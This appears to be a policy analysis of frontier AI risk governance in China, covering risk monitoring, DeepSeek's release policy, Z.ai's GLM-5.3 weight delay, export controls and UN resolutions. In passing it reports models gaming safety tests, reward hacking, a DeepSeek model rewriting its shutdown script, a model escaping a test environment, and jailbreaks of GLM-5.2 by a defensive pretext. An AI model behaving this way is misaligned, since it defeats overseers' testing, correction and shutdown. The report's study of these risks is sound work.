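Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeats its tests on new models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers, because earlier results become outdated as new models appear. It gives each model a separate risk index for hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

The index reflects safeguards as well as ability, so the most capable model may not have the highest index. If two models are equally good at finding software flaws but one refuses nearly all malicious requests, that one should get the lower index. This is how the GPT and Claude families, from OpenAI and Anthropic, could have consistently low indices while being among the world's strongest models.

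*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reported the platform's first results, which showed record highs in all four areas for models released over the previous year. The peak index, the highest that any model had reached so far, rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for hacking and 17 per cent for chemical risks. Because the peak cannot fall, one careless release can set a record even while most developers are improving.

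The results for individual model families are more informative about China. The risks from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, including hacking, spiked early and then declined. The models' abilities were presumably still growing, so the declines suggest that their safeguards improved faster, though none of the binding rules required this.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that risk trends were "splitting apart" in the first quarter of the year. Safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One plausible reason is that Chinese developers have years of practice training models to refuse banned political questions, and training them to refuse requests for malware is much the same. Preventing an agent from deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown requires changing how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Concordia's monitoring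 also covers foreign developers, so this isn't a purely Chinese weakness.

By August, Concordia AI had reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched the second version of the platform on 19 July, at WAIC in Shanghai. A new version usually has harder or different tests, so comparing this rise with the 2025 percentages would be unwise. Even so, a severalfold rise would be difficult to explain by new tests alone, particularly in a year when AI agents became much more capable.

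TC260's concern about models that recognise when they are being tested applies to all these measurements. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

### What developers publish

Developers know more about their models than any outside tester, but Chinese developers rarely share what they know. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models. Nine models, about 1% of the total, had a result available by the time of release. The researchers found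 no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

The count makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. It goes back to 2021, when hardly any developers anywhere tested for frontier risks, and it gives a minor model the same weight as a company's flagship. It also leaves out private testing, such as the testing DeepSeek had reportedly done. But counting companies instead of models gives a similar impression. In a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

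Private tests may help a company make better decisions, but they are much less useful to outsiders, who can't check the methods or learn that a model did badly.

Staffing is another sign of developers' priorities. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. CMLKevin and Sun have some inside knowledge because they run a training community whose students include employees of these companies. They also want funding to supply the missing expertise, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage.

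CMLKevin and Sun give the example of "reward hacking", in which a model learns to score well on a training task without doing it properly. Two-thirds of the training tasks that Xiaomi published for one of its models leaked hints through the logs of past code changes. A model that finds these hints can score well without solving the problem, and it may learn to look for loopholes elsewhere. According to CMLKevin and Sun, project leaders prefer to assign senior researchers to making models more capable, and companies widely see a slower development cycle as too costly.

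### ByteDance and Moonshot in 2026

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made the largest organisational change. In August it reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, on a par with Seed, its main AI research unit, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October Seed set up its own team, Alignment & Preparedness, whose remit includes the safety of AI agents and risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a report that no other frontier lab in China had such a department.

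Seed began recruiting ten researchers for the team in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. If CMLKevin and Sun are about right, ten people would at least match the whole safety staff of a typical Chinese competitor. Seed also promised the team computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get, and said it would seek independent testing, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The computing power may matter more than the number of recruits, because researchers can't test large models thoroughly without it.

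Seed gave a commercial reason, describing safety and alignment as core capabilities that will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. This fits Xiaomeng Lu's account, in which companies with competitive models have to address their customers' worries. The commercial motive suggests that the team will find it easier to fix an unreliable agent than to hold back a profitable model, though it doesn't make the work less useful.

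Moonshot made a narrower change. Concordia AI reported in late October that the company had moved to curb the use of its Kimi models for cyber offence. Two months earlier, Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in Britain, a highly public incident that gave Moonshot a reason to act.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek made the most extensive written commitments. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", which covers hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI had reported in October on how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking by agents.

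DeepSeek offers its models as an online service and as weights to download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that each now needs a separate approval, so a model that is safe enough for the online service won't automatically qualify for download. The company places a model in one of three tiers for each area of risk, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Policy; Its Strongest Models Face Stricter Review Before Open Release").

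| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same, plus a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

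Under DeepSeek's policy, a new model that was mediocre at chemistry but better at hacking than any model already available to download would be rated L1 for chemistry and at least L2 for hacking, and the ethics committee would have to approve the release of its weights. If it matched the best closed models at hacking, DeepSeek would also have to find a safety margin. If the remaining risk was too high, the company could pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) ("DeepSeek Discloses Systemic Risk Policy and Sets Red Lines for Open Release").

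DeepSeek will test every model it considers releasing openly without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. In a test by Concordia AI about a week before this policy came out, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

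The policy also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. DeepSeek tests for both, because a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is less worrying than one that deceives them unprompted. It tests separately whether its safeguards work.

The tiers are flawed because they depend on other companies' models. If a competitor releases open weights that are excellent at hacking, the bar for L2 rises, and DeepSeek can release anything slightly weaker as L1, without the red-line analysis. This has some logic, since a criminal could download the competitor's model instead. But if other developers copied the scheme, a reckless release by any of them would relax the checks for all.

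Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek follows its own rules. The company keeps the record of the safety margin internally. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, law, safety and product, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need.

DeepSeek's policy shows signs of both Chinese and European influence, which bears on whether official concern reached the company. Its red-line categories refer to the second version of the Shanghai framework, which came from a state-backed lab. The ethics committee may owe something to the binding ethics review measures of April 2026, which require companies to have one. But the four areas of risk also closely match those in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and "systemic risk" is the EU's term. DeepSeek may have been thinking of European regulators as much as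 Chinese ones.

Twelve companies worldwide had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. DeepSeek's policy brings the total to at least 13. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments and was not on CnAISDA's list, yet it now has the kind of policy that the Chinese signatories in Seoul had promised but not delivered.

### How far the gap is Chinese

Published policies abroad have many of the same weaknesses as DeepSeek's. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though fuller than DeepSeek's, sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides. DeepSeek compares quite well on the last point because it names the committee that must approve a release.

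Foreign companies have also weakened their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company can't solve a collective problem by stopping alone. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse that decision.

The larger gap between Chinese and American developers is in what they disclose and the delays they accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and other American developers publish long reports on dangerous capabilities with their major models, but few Chinese companies do. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, as 刘 also reports. The closest Chinese case is Zhipu's delayed release of GLM-5.3. DeepSeek's new policy allows for a similar delay, but the company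 has not yet had to show that it would accept one.

Legal requirements explain part of this gap. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's law takes effect a year later and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Companies that don't sign the EU's voluntary code must show by other means that they meet the binding duties behind it. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller American frameworks to these approaching deadlines. Sheehan's explanation, that American labs test voluntarily because the law requires little of them, was more accurate in 2024 than it is now.

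### Could Beijing require frontier safety policies?

If legal deadlines produced better policies in America, they might do the same in China. Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese regulators could impose such deadlines under their existing powers.

They first argue that frontier safety policies would help China prepare for AI emergencies, which Chinese leaders have already asked for plans to handle. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and a frontier safety policy would help with prevention and monitoring. The developer decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what precautions each would require, then regularly tests whether its models are close to having them. Without such a policy, a company would have to work out its precautions during a crisis.

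As a next step, Zhang and colleagues would use the filing system to add a frontier safety policy to the documents a provider must keep, and tests for catastrophic risks to the existing assessment. The policy would have to cover several capability thresholds that the company's current model has not reached. Regulators could require the tests that the Shanghai AI Lab already uses. They could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or set the precautions themselves. A national AI law could eventually give these requirements a firmer basis.

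Ng had already proposed adding tests to filing. Also requiring a policy is an improvement because it makes the company plan for models it hasn't built yet. This partly makes up for how late filing happens. A developer that never offered its model to the public would still avoid both requirements.

Regulators would also need to decide who has to comply. Hundreds of services have completed filing, and most of them could never produce a model capable of helping with a weapon. Requiring a homework app company to plan for catastrophes, for example, would serve no purpose. One option would be to cover only systems above a computing threshold, using the register TC260 suggested in 2024.

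Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that companies that audit themselves may underreport problems, that government requirements may become rigid, and that safety policies do little about dangers nobody has thought to test for. They still favour a legal duty over voluntary promises. Anthropic's retreat in February supports their position, since a company can't withdraw from a law.

The legal route is short, so the main question is whether regulators want to take it. Zhang and colleagues cite TC260's February 2024 warning about long-term risks as a precedent, but TC260 dropped that warning from the national standard. At the time, no large Chinese developer had published a policy that TC260 could have used as a model or cited as evidence that companies could handle the burden. DeepSeek has since published such a policy.

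## Open-weight models and export controls

Chinese developers win foreign users largely by publishing their models' weights. A limit on open releases purely for safety would sacrifice some of that appeal, so it could help distinguish between the three readings. The closest Beijing came to such a limit in 2026 was a draft of export controls with several purposes. The developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, withheld a model's weights for safety reasons, but only for eleven days.

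### Why a release is final

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall or repair them. It also can't watch for misuse, ban customers or switch the model off, as it could with an online service.

Safeguards on open-weight models can also be removed. Developers train a model to refuse requests such as writing malware, but anyone with the weights can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. This costs far less than the original training because the model already has the knowledge. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, therefore recommends releasing a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated.

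The same retraining can remove political refusals. A government that cared only about information control would therefore have a reason to stop companies from publishing model weights, yet China has let them do so. This suggests that information control is not its only concern, but the evidence is modest because the CAC's rules mainly protect the public in China, who can use filed services with the filters on.

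### What China gains from openness

Most American developers charge for access to recover the cost of training. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila, considers five explanations for why Chinese companies don't charge, and notes that several may be true at once.

Chinese developers release open-weight models partly for commercial reasons. Graham Webster points out in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that DeepSeek's open releases brought attention that helps start-ups find investors and staff. People who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may also buy more Chinese cloud services. Another reason is a shortage of chips. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights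 lets customers run the model on their own chips, so American chip controls probably make Chinese developers more open.

The diplomatic gains could last longer. In the DigiChina forum, Schaefer describes the foreign dependence that open models can create as a once-in-a-generation opportunity for China. An essay in Lawfare argues that the main contest is over whose models everyone else builds on, and that the advantage of an early position grows over time. At WAIC on 17 July, Xi urged the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source," according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

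Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A foreign company that needs open weights but avoids Chinese models therefore gives up about three months of progress.

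The small gap also makes open releases riskier. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed American service, defenders may have only about three months before it is available in an open-weight model, whose use nobody can monitor.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep tested it separately and found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Hackers on Russian-language forums found they could get past its weak refusals by saying "I want to protect my company from brute-force attacks." Some got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits.

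Jason Baker, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, cautioned that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found in real use was not very good yet. GLM-5.2 also proved useful to defenders. Hugging Face used it to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after guardrails stopped American models from helping.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai said it needed time to test the model and strengthen its controls because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), says this ability developed faster than Z.ai expected.

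According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them. The company can't have been completely surprised, since it had trained the model on hacking tasks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, it scored 54.4 per cent, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4 per cent but well behind Mythos 5's 78 per cent.

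During the delay, vetted security partners were to evaluate the model. Z.ai also added safeguards against malicious requests and reserved the most sensitive features for those partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The company admitted that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, so these safeguards would protect only against users who did not remove them.

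Giving defenders a head start may help more. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects for bugs. Maintainers could then fix some of the flaws before attackers had the new model, though they had only eleven days.

Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Anyone could download them under a permissive licence with one clause that applies above $10 billion. noze found that the release included the licence and notes on how Z.ai ran its benchmarks, both of which the announcement had lacked. Neither shows what the security partners found or whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

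Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before. That makes the delay an important precedent, but it cost Z.ai little, because the company was already selling access to GLM-5.3 through subscriptions and its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. For eleven days, anyone who wanted the model had to use Z.ai's service, which may even have brought in some revenue. During the delay, Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

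Z.ai may also have wanted to show regulators that it could be careful without being forced to. By early July, China's commerce ministry had called in Z.ai and two other companies to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that the options went as far as a ban on public release.

The delay is therefore some evidence of concern among developers. It is much weaker evidence of concern in the Chinese government, since there is no sign that officials ordered it.

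The danger created by the release is also disputed. On 17 August Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, a competitor of Z.ai, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be excessive, citing a joint test of Kimi K3 by the American and British AI institutes. K3 failed in all 41 ExploitBench tasks to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. However, K3 scored only 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, so its failures offer limited reassurance about GLM-5.3.

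### How the export controls came about

Officials in Beijing had been discussing restrictions since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks and the NDRC took part. The options under discussion ranged from only requiring companies to register basic tools to keeping China's most capable future models for domestic use.

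The timing suggests that rivalry is at least as strong a motive as safety. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that on 12 June the US Commerce Department had blocked foreigners from using some of Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos 5. It also reports that Chinese officials considered making the theft or leak of a company's model technology a national security offence. That would protect trade secrets but would not stop a company from publishing a dangerous model of its own.

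In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported analysts' warnings that regulation could soon change because models such as GLM-5.2 were closing in on the frontier. Schaefer said on Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* that Beijing is balancing the competitiveness of its models, the cybersecurity questions they raise and their controllability. In a September analysis for Concordia AI, Wagner likewise described China's policy as weighing the risks of open-weight models against their benefits. In both accounts, officials see a real danger but don't think it outweighs everything else.

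Xi's July speech, which warned about loss of control, fits this description. Schaefer took Xi's support for open source to mean that China was not ready to give up open releases despite the safety concerns.

### What the October draft covers

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Companies must register before exporting a listed technology. The public comment period closed on 15 November.

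The fullest explanation came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises it, and *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds the two entries on hacking tools.

| Technology | Treatment in the draft | Aim it fits best |
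|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive official category | Banned | Protecting data |
| Large models of any size trained on "important data" | Restricted | Protecting data |
| Agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure | Banned | State security |
| Agents above a set level of performance | Restricted | Technology protection or safety |
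| Generation of malicious code | Banned | Safety |
| Discovery of vulnerabilities | Restricted | Safety, or keeping a cyber advantage |
| AI chip design and fast links for large computing clusters | On the list | Technology protection |

The draft also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would qualify on size alone. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, so it would have to qualify another way, such as by ranking in the top ten. It might also fall under the entry on hacking tools because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities, if that entry covers general-purpose models.

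The rules don't apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through an app, a website or an API. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants more oversight when a company transfers the underlying technology or deploys it on servers abroad.

### Safety, technology or leverage

The entries on hacking tools are the best evidence that the controls are meant to improve safety. The exemption for online services could also make sense for safety, because the provider keeps the weights and can cut off a customer who misuses the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that controls on open-weight models work only at the right chokepoints. Registration before export at least happens before the weights are public.

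Most of the list is better explained by a wish to protect technology than by a wish to prevent misuse. Chip designs and cluster links would help a foreign competitor but not a terrorist trying to make a virus. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) also reports that the ministries put AI in the same revision as biomedicine and solar power. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as a limit on tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and competition with Washington.

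In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that China has leverage because it spent two years getting foreign users to rely on its cheap open models and is now making clear that it could stop releasing them. The threat works only for future models, because users can keep the weights they already have. It could also backfire by giving cautious governments a reason to choose other suppliers. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* already treats the draft as a possible turn away from openness.

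Overall, the draft suggests that the controls are mainly about influence and, to a lesser extent, cyberattacks. They depend partly on what data a company used and apply only to technology that leaves the country, whereas a rule written mainly for safety would depend on what a model could do if anyone misused it.

Stricter rules may still follow. TC260 gave more attention to open-source risks in 2025, and according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), with requirements that depend on the level of risk. DeepSeek's December policy works similarly, but it is the company's own rule.

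Open releases continue for now. On 22 October, six days after the ministries published the draft, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. A week later, Concordia AI's Brief #31 concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

The quick approvals suggest that registration did not involve a long new safety review, though the companies may have started preparing during the summer. Beijing apparently did not make a frontier safety policy a condition of approval. DeepSeek published its policy six weeks later, and Zhang and colleagues found that MiniMax was among the Seoul signatories without one.

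## China's record on civilian AI resolutions in the General Assembly

As far as the public record shows, China has not opposed any of the General Assembly's main decisions on civilian AI. It wrote one resolution, co-sponsored an American one and, according to Russian media, voted for a Russian draft that the United States and the European Union rejected. Neither of the two resolutions from 2024 mentions loss of control over AI or the use of AI to help make weapons, so China's support for them is weak evidence of its views on frontier risk and better evidence of how it wants countries to share and trade AI technology.

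| Decision | Who drafted or proposed it | Result | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, March 2024 | United States | Adopted without a vote | Co-sponsor |
| Resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | China | Adopted without a vote | Sponsor |
| Resolution 79/325 on a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, August 2025 | The Assembly's president, after talks among member states | Adopted | The president submitted it, so China was not a sponsor |
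| Appointment of the panel's 40 members, February 2026 | UN Secretary-General | 117 in favour, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Not among the four that opposed or abstained |
| Draft on the panel and the Dialogue, November 2026 | Russia | Approved in committee, 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions; plenary due in December | In favour, according to Russian media |

### The American resolution of March 2024

Resolution 78/265 was the Assembly's first on AI. The United States submitted the draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), on 11 March 2024 with 55 sponsors. China was not one of them, but it added its name within the next ten days. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been working since December to win China's support. American diplomats accepted comments from 120 countries,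 and developing countries secured new passages on the threat to jobs and the need for electricity and broadband. Axios mentions no concession to China.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March without a vote. More than 120 states had co-sponsored it by then, according to Mishra's article for the UN's news service, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, points out that the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In the resolution, the phrase applies only to civilian systems and stands for nine qualities. The systems should be human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and "responsible", and they should respect human rights and international law, preserve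 privacy and serve sustainable development. This list gives engineers little guidance on how to stop an AI agent from disabling its own off switch. The closest quality is "reliable", which the Assembly doesn't define.

The preamble also lists harms that could follow from careless or malicious use of AI. Most are social: wider gaps between rich and poor countries, discrimination, damage to the integrity of information, and violations of privacy and other rights. The last is a higher risk of "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". This wording is broad enough to cover a faulty delivery robot as well as, arguably, an engineered virus or a model that escapes its developer.

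The practical measures are somewhat stronger. The Assembly encourages states to promote 17 of them, and several would be useful against frontier risks:

- finding, testing for and reducing risks before deployment;
- letting users and outsiders report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents;
- investing in physical security and the security of AI systems;
- sharing information about the risks of AI systems, including advanced ones.

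The list also includes human oversight, in the narrow sense that someone harmed by an automated decision, such as a loan refusal, should be able to have a person review it.

China could support all of this without changing anything at home. Its filing system already required tests before a public launch, and its regulators were pursuing another of the 17 measures, labelling AI-generated content, for their own reasons. The Assembly also told states to act "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. The resolution sets goals and principles, but according to the legal note, it creates no rules and doesn't start work on a treaty.

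The firmest passage is on human rights. The Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". On the control reading, one would expect China to resist such language, but it co-sponsored the resolution. This is weak evidence against that reading. It would be stronger if some body had the power to decide which systems violate the standard, but each government can currently decide that its own systems comply.

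### The Chinese resolution of July 2024

On 1 July 2024, the General Assembly adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), also without a vote. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, including the United States. China had held four rounds of consultations, according to *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried in China Daily. Xinhua describes the result as 140 countries "saying yes", though these countries co-sponsored the draft rather than voting for it.

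The resolution is almost entirely about helping developing countries acquire AI skills and technology. Eleven of the 15 paragraphs after the preamble mention capacity-building by name. They encourage richer states to offer training courses, joint laboratories, technical assistance and more money. The last one requests a report from the Secretary-General on the difficulties developing countries face.

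| Subject | American resolution (78/265) | Chinese resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | Nine qualities | The first six of the nine, without privacy, sustainable development or "responsible" |
| Harms | A list, from discrimination to accidents and malicious actors | "Potential risks and challenges", with algorithmic bias mentioned later |
| Tests before deployment | Encouraged | No request |
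| Reports of incidents | Encouraged | No request |
| Help for developing countries | A major theme | The main subject |
| Open-source AI | Research on benefits and risks | Benefits and risks, with more emphasis on wider use |
| Human rights | States should stop using systems that can't comply | States must respect them |
| Trade and investment | An "enabling" environment for innovation | A "non-discriminatory" business environment |
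| Loss of control, or help with weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

China's drafters evidently worked from the American text, since both preambles warn about the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems. The American version then lists the harms, but the Chinese sentence ends with "potential risks and challenges", which the resolution never specifies.

China's resolution does not repeat the American resolution's list of dangers, but it had little need to, since it dealt with training and equipment and reaffirmed the American text, which was barely three months old. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary and described the American one as "more general". Still, when China had its first chance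 to write an AI resolution for the whole world, it chose to write about access.

China probably didn't get everything it wanted. In *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, Razdan quotes Fu as saying that a "fragmented approach" to AI would benefit nobody and that China wanted to emphasise the UN's part in governing AI. In the adopted text, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation, which the UN had coordinated for decades. The passage on open models also seems to be a compromise. The Assembly praises their benefits "among other methods and business models" and mentions their risks, so a government whose companies sell closed models could accept it.

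### The "non-discriminatory" business environment

In paragraph 6 of China's resolution, the Assembly calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The paragraph has little to do with training or equipment, and it doesn't mention sanctions, chips or export controls.

Fu made the connection himself. Ten days before the adoption, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Lederer reports that at a press conference after the adoption, Fu said China was "firmly opposed to these sanctions" and did not think American actions fostered an inclusive business environment. He was objecting directly to a limit on investment, but the same argument applies to limits on chip sales, which also treat Chinese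 buyers differently because of their nationality.

A second passage may have the same purpose. In the preamble, the Assembly notes "with concern" that actions contrary to international law and the UN Charter could hold back AI. Chinese diplomats often use this language to describe sanctions that the Security Council has not approved.

The United States co-sponsored the resolution anyway, and it could reconcile the text with its own controls in several ways. The resolution is non-binding and covers only civilian AI, while Washington defends its chip controls mainly on military grounds. Technology transfer is also to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so a state that doesn't agree needn't transfer anything.

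The scope of paragraph 6 is also unclear. The resolution defines the life cycle of an AI system to include sale and procurement, so the paragraph would seem to cover a refusal to sell a finished AI system to certain countries. Chips are only a component of such systems, and whether the paragraph covers them is arguable. China may also find the paragraph inconvenient if it adopts its October 2026 draft export controls, because a foreign company that can't obtain a restricted Chinese AI agent could cite China's own resolution in its objection.

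This episode gives limited support to McGuire's claim that China treats safety talks as a route to technology. China used a development resolution to object to American restrictions. But it didn't make its support for the American resolution depend on the United States lifting them, and it gained only a phrase that its diplomats can cite.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy, and decided to create an international scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments on how to govern it. They settled the details in August 2025.

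China's part in those talks is hard to establish. General Assembly records list the Assembly's president as submitting the final draft, so there is no list of sponsors to show which governments pushed hardest for it. Spain and Costa Rica ran the negotiations. The first consultation was on 17 January 2025 and the first full draft appeared on 19 March, according to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

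Successive drafts of the resolution changed how the panel's scientists would be chosen. In a May 2025 version, a committee of 20 would choose them, with half the committee elected by member states and half appointed by the Secretary-General, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). In the final version, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them. In late June, negotiators also added an explicit statement that the resolution concerns only non-military AI, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports. China's 2024 resolution has a similar exclusion, but so does the American one, and many governments prefer to discuss weapons elsewhere. There is too little evidence to credit China with either change.

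The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets the rules for a panel of 40 scientists. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. Each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can therefore describe the evidence that models resist shutdown, but they can't tell governments how to respond.

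The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its seven topics include two that China favours, capacity gaps and open-source models, as well as human rights and "robust human oversight" of AI systems. The topic of human oversight is the closest the Assembly has come to addressing loss of control. With up to 193 governments taking part, there is little time for each topic, so it matters a good deal which ones they emphasise.

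China made its preference clear in February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the panel. The appointment would normally have been made without a vote, but the United States asked for one. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and objected to UN attempts to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

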